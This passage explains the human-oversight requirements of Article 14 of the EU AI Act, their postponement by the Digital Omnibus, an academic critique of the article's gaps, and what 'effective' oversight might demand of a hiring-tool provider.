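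These duties do not apply yet. They were due to cover the listed uses, such as hiring, from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

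Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but contains little about the overseer's intentions, apart from the incentive that the Act's penalties create. They also find its requirements uneven. The article specifies a stop button but does not define "understand", names only one of many biases, and does not mention understanding the system's inputs.

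Making people aware of a weakness may do little to correct it. Participants in the experiment with silent defects knew that the automatic checks were limited, but still left most of the defects in place. Much therefore depends on how courts and standards bodies interpret "effectively". If they read it as Green would, the provider of a hiring tool will need evidence that the people overseeing it can catch its errors. Suppose recruiters could stop the tool at any moment but noticed only one unfair rejection in ten. The provider might still be in breach of Article 14. The firm using the tool would be judged separately, under Article 26, on whether its recruiters had the competence and training for the job.
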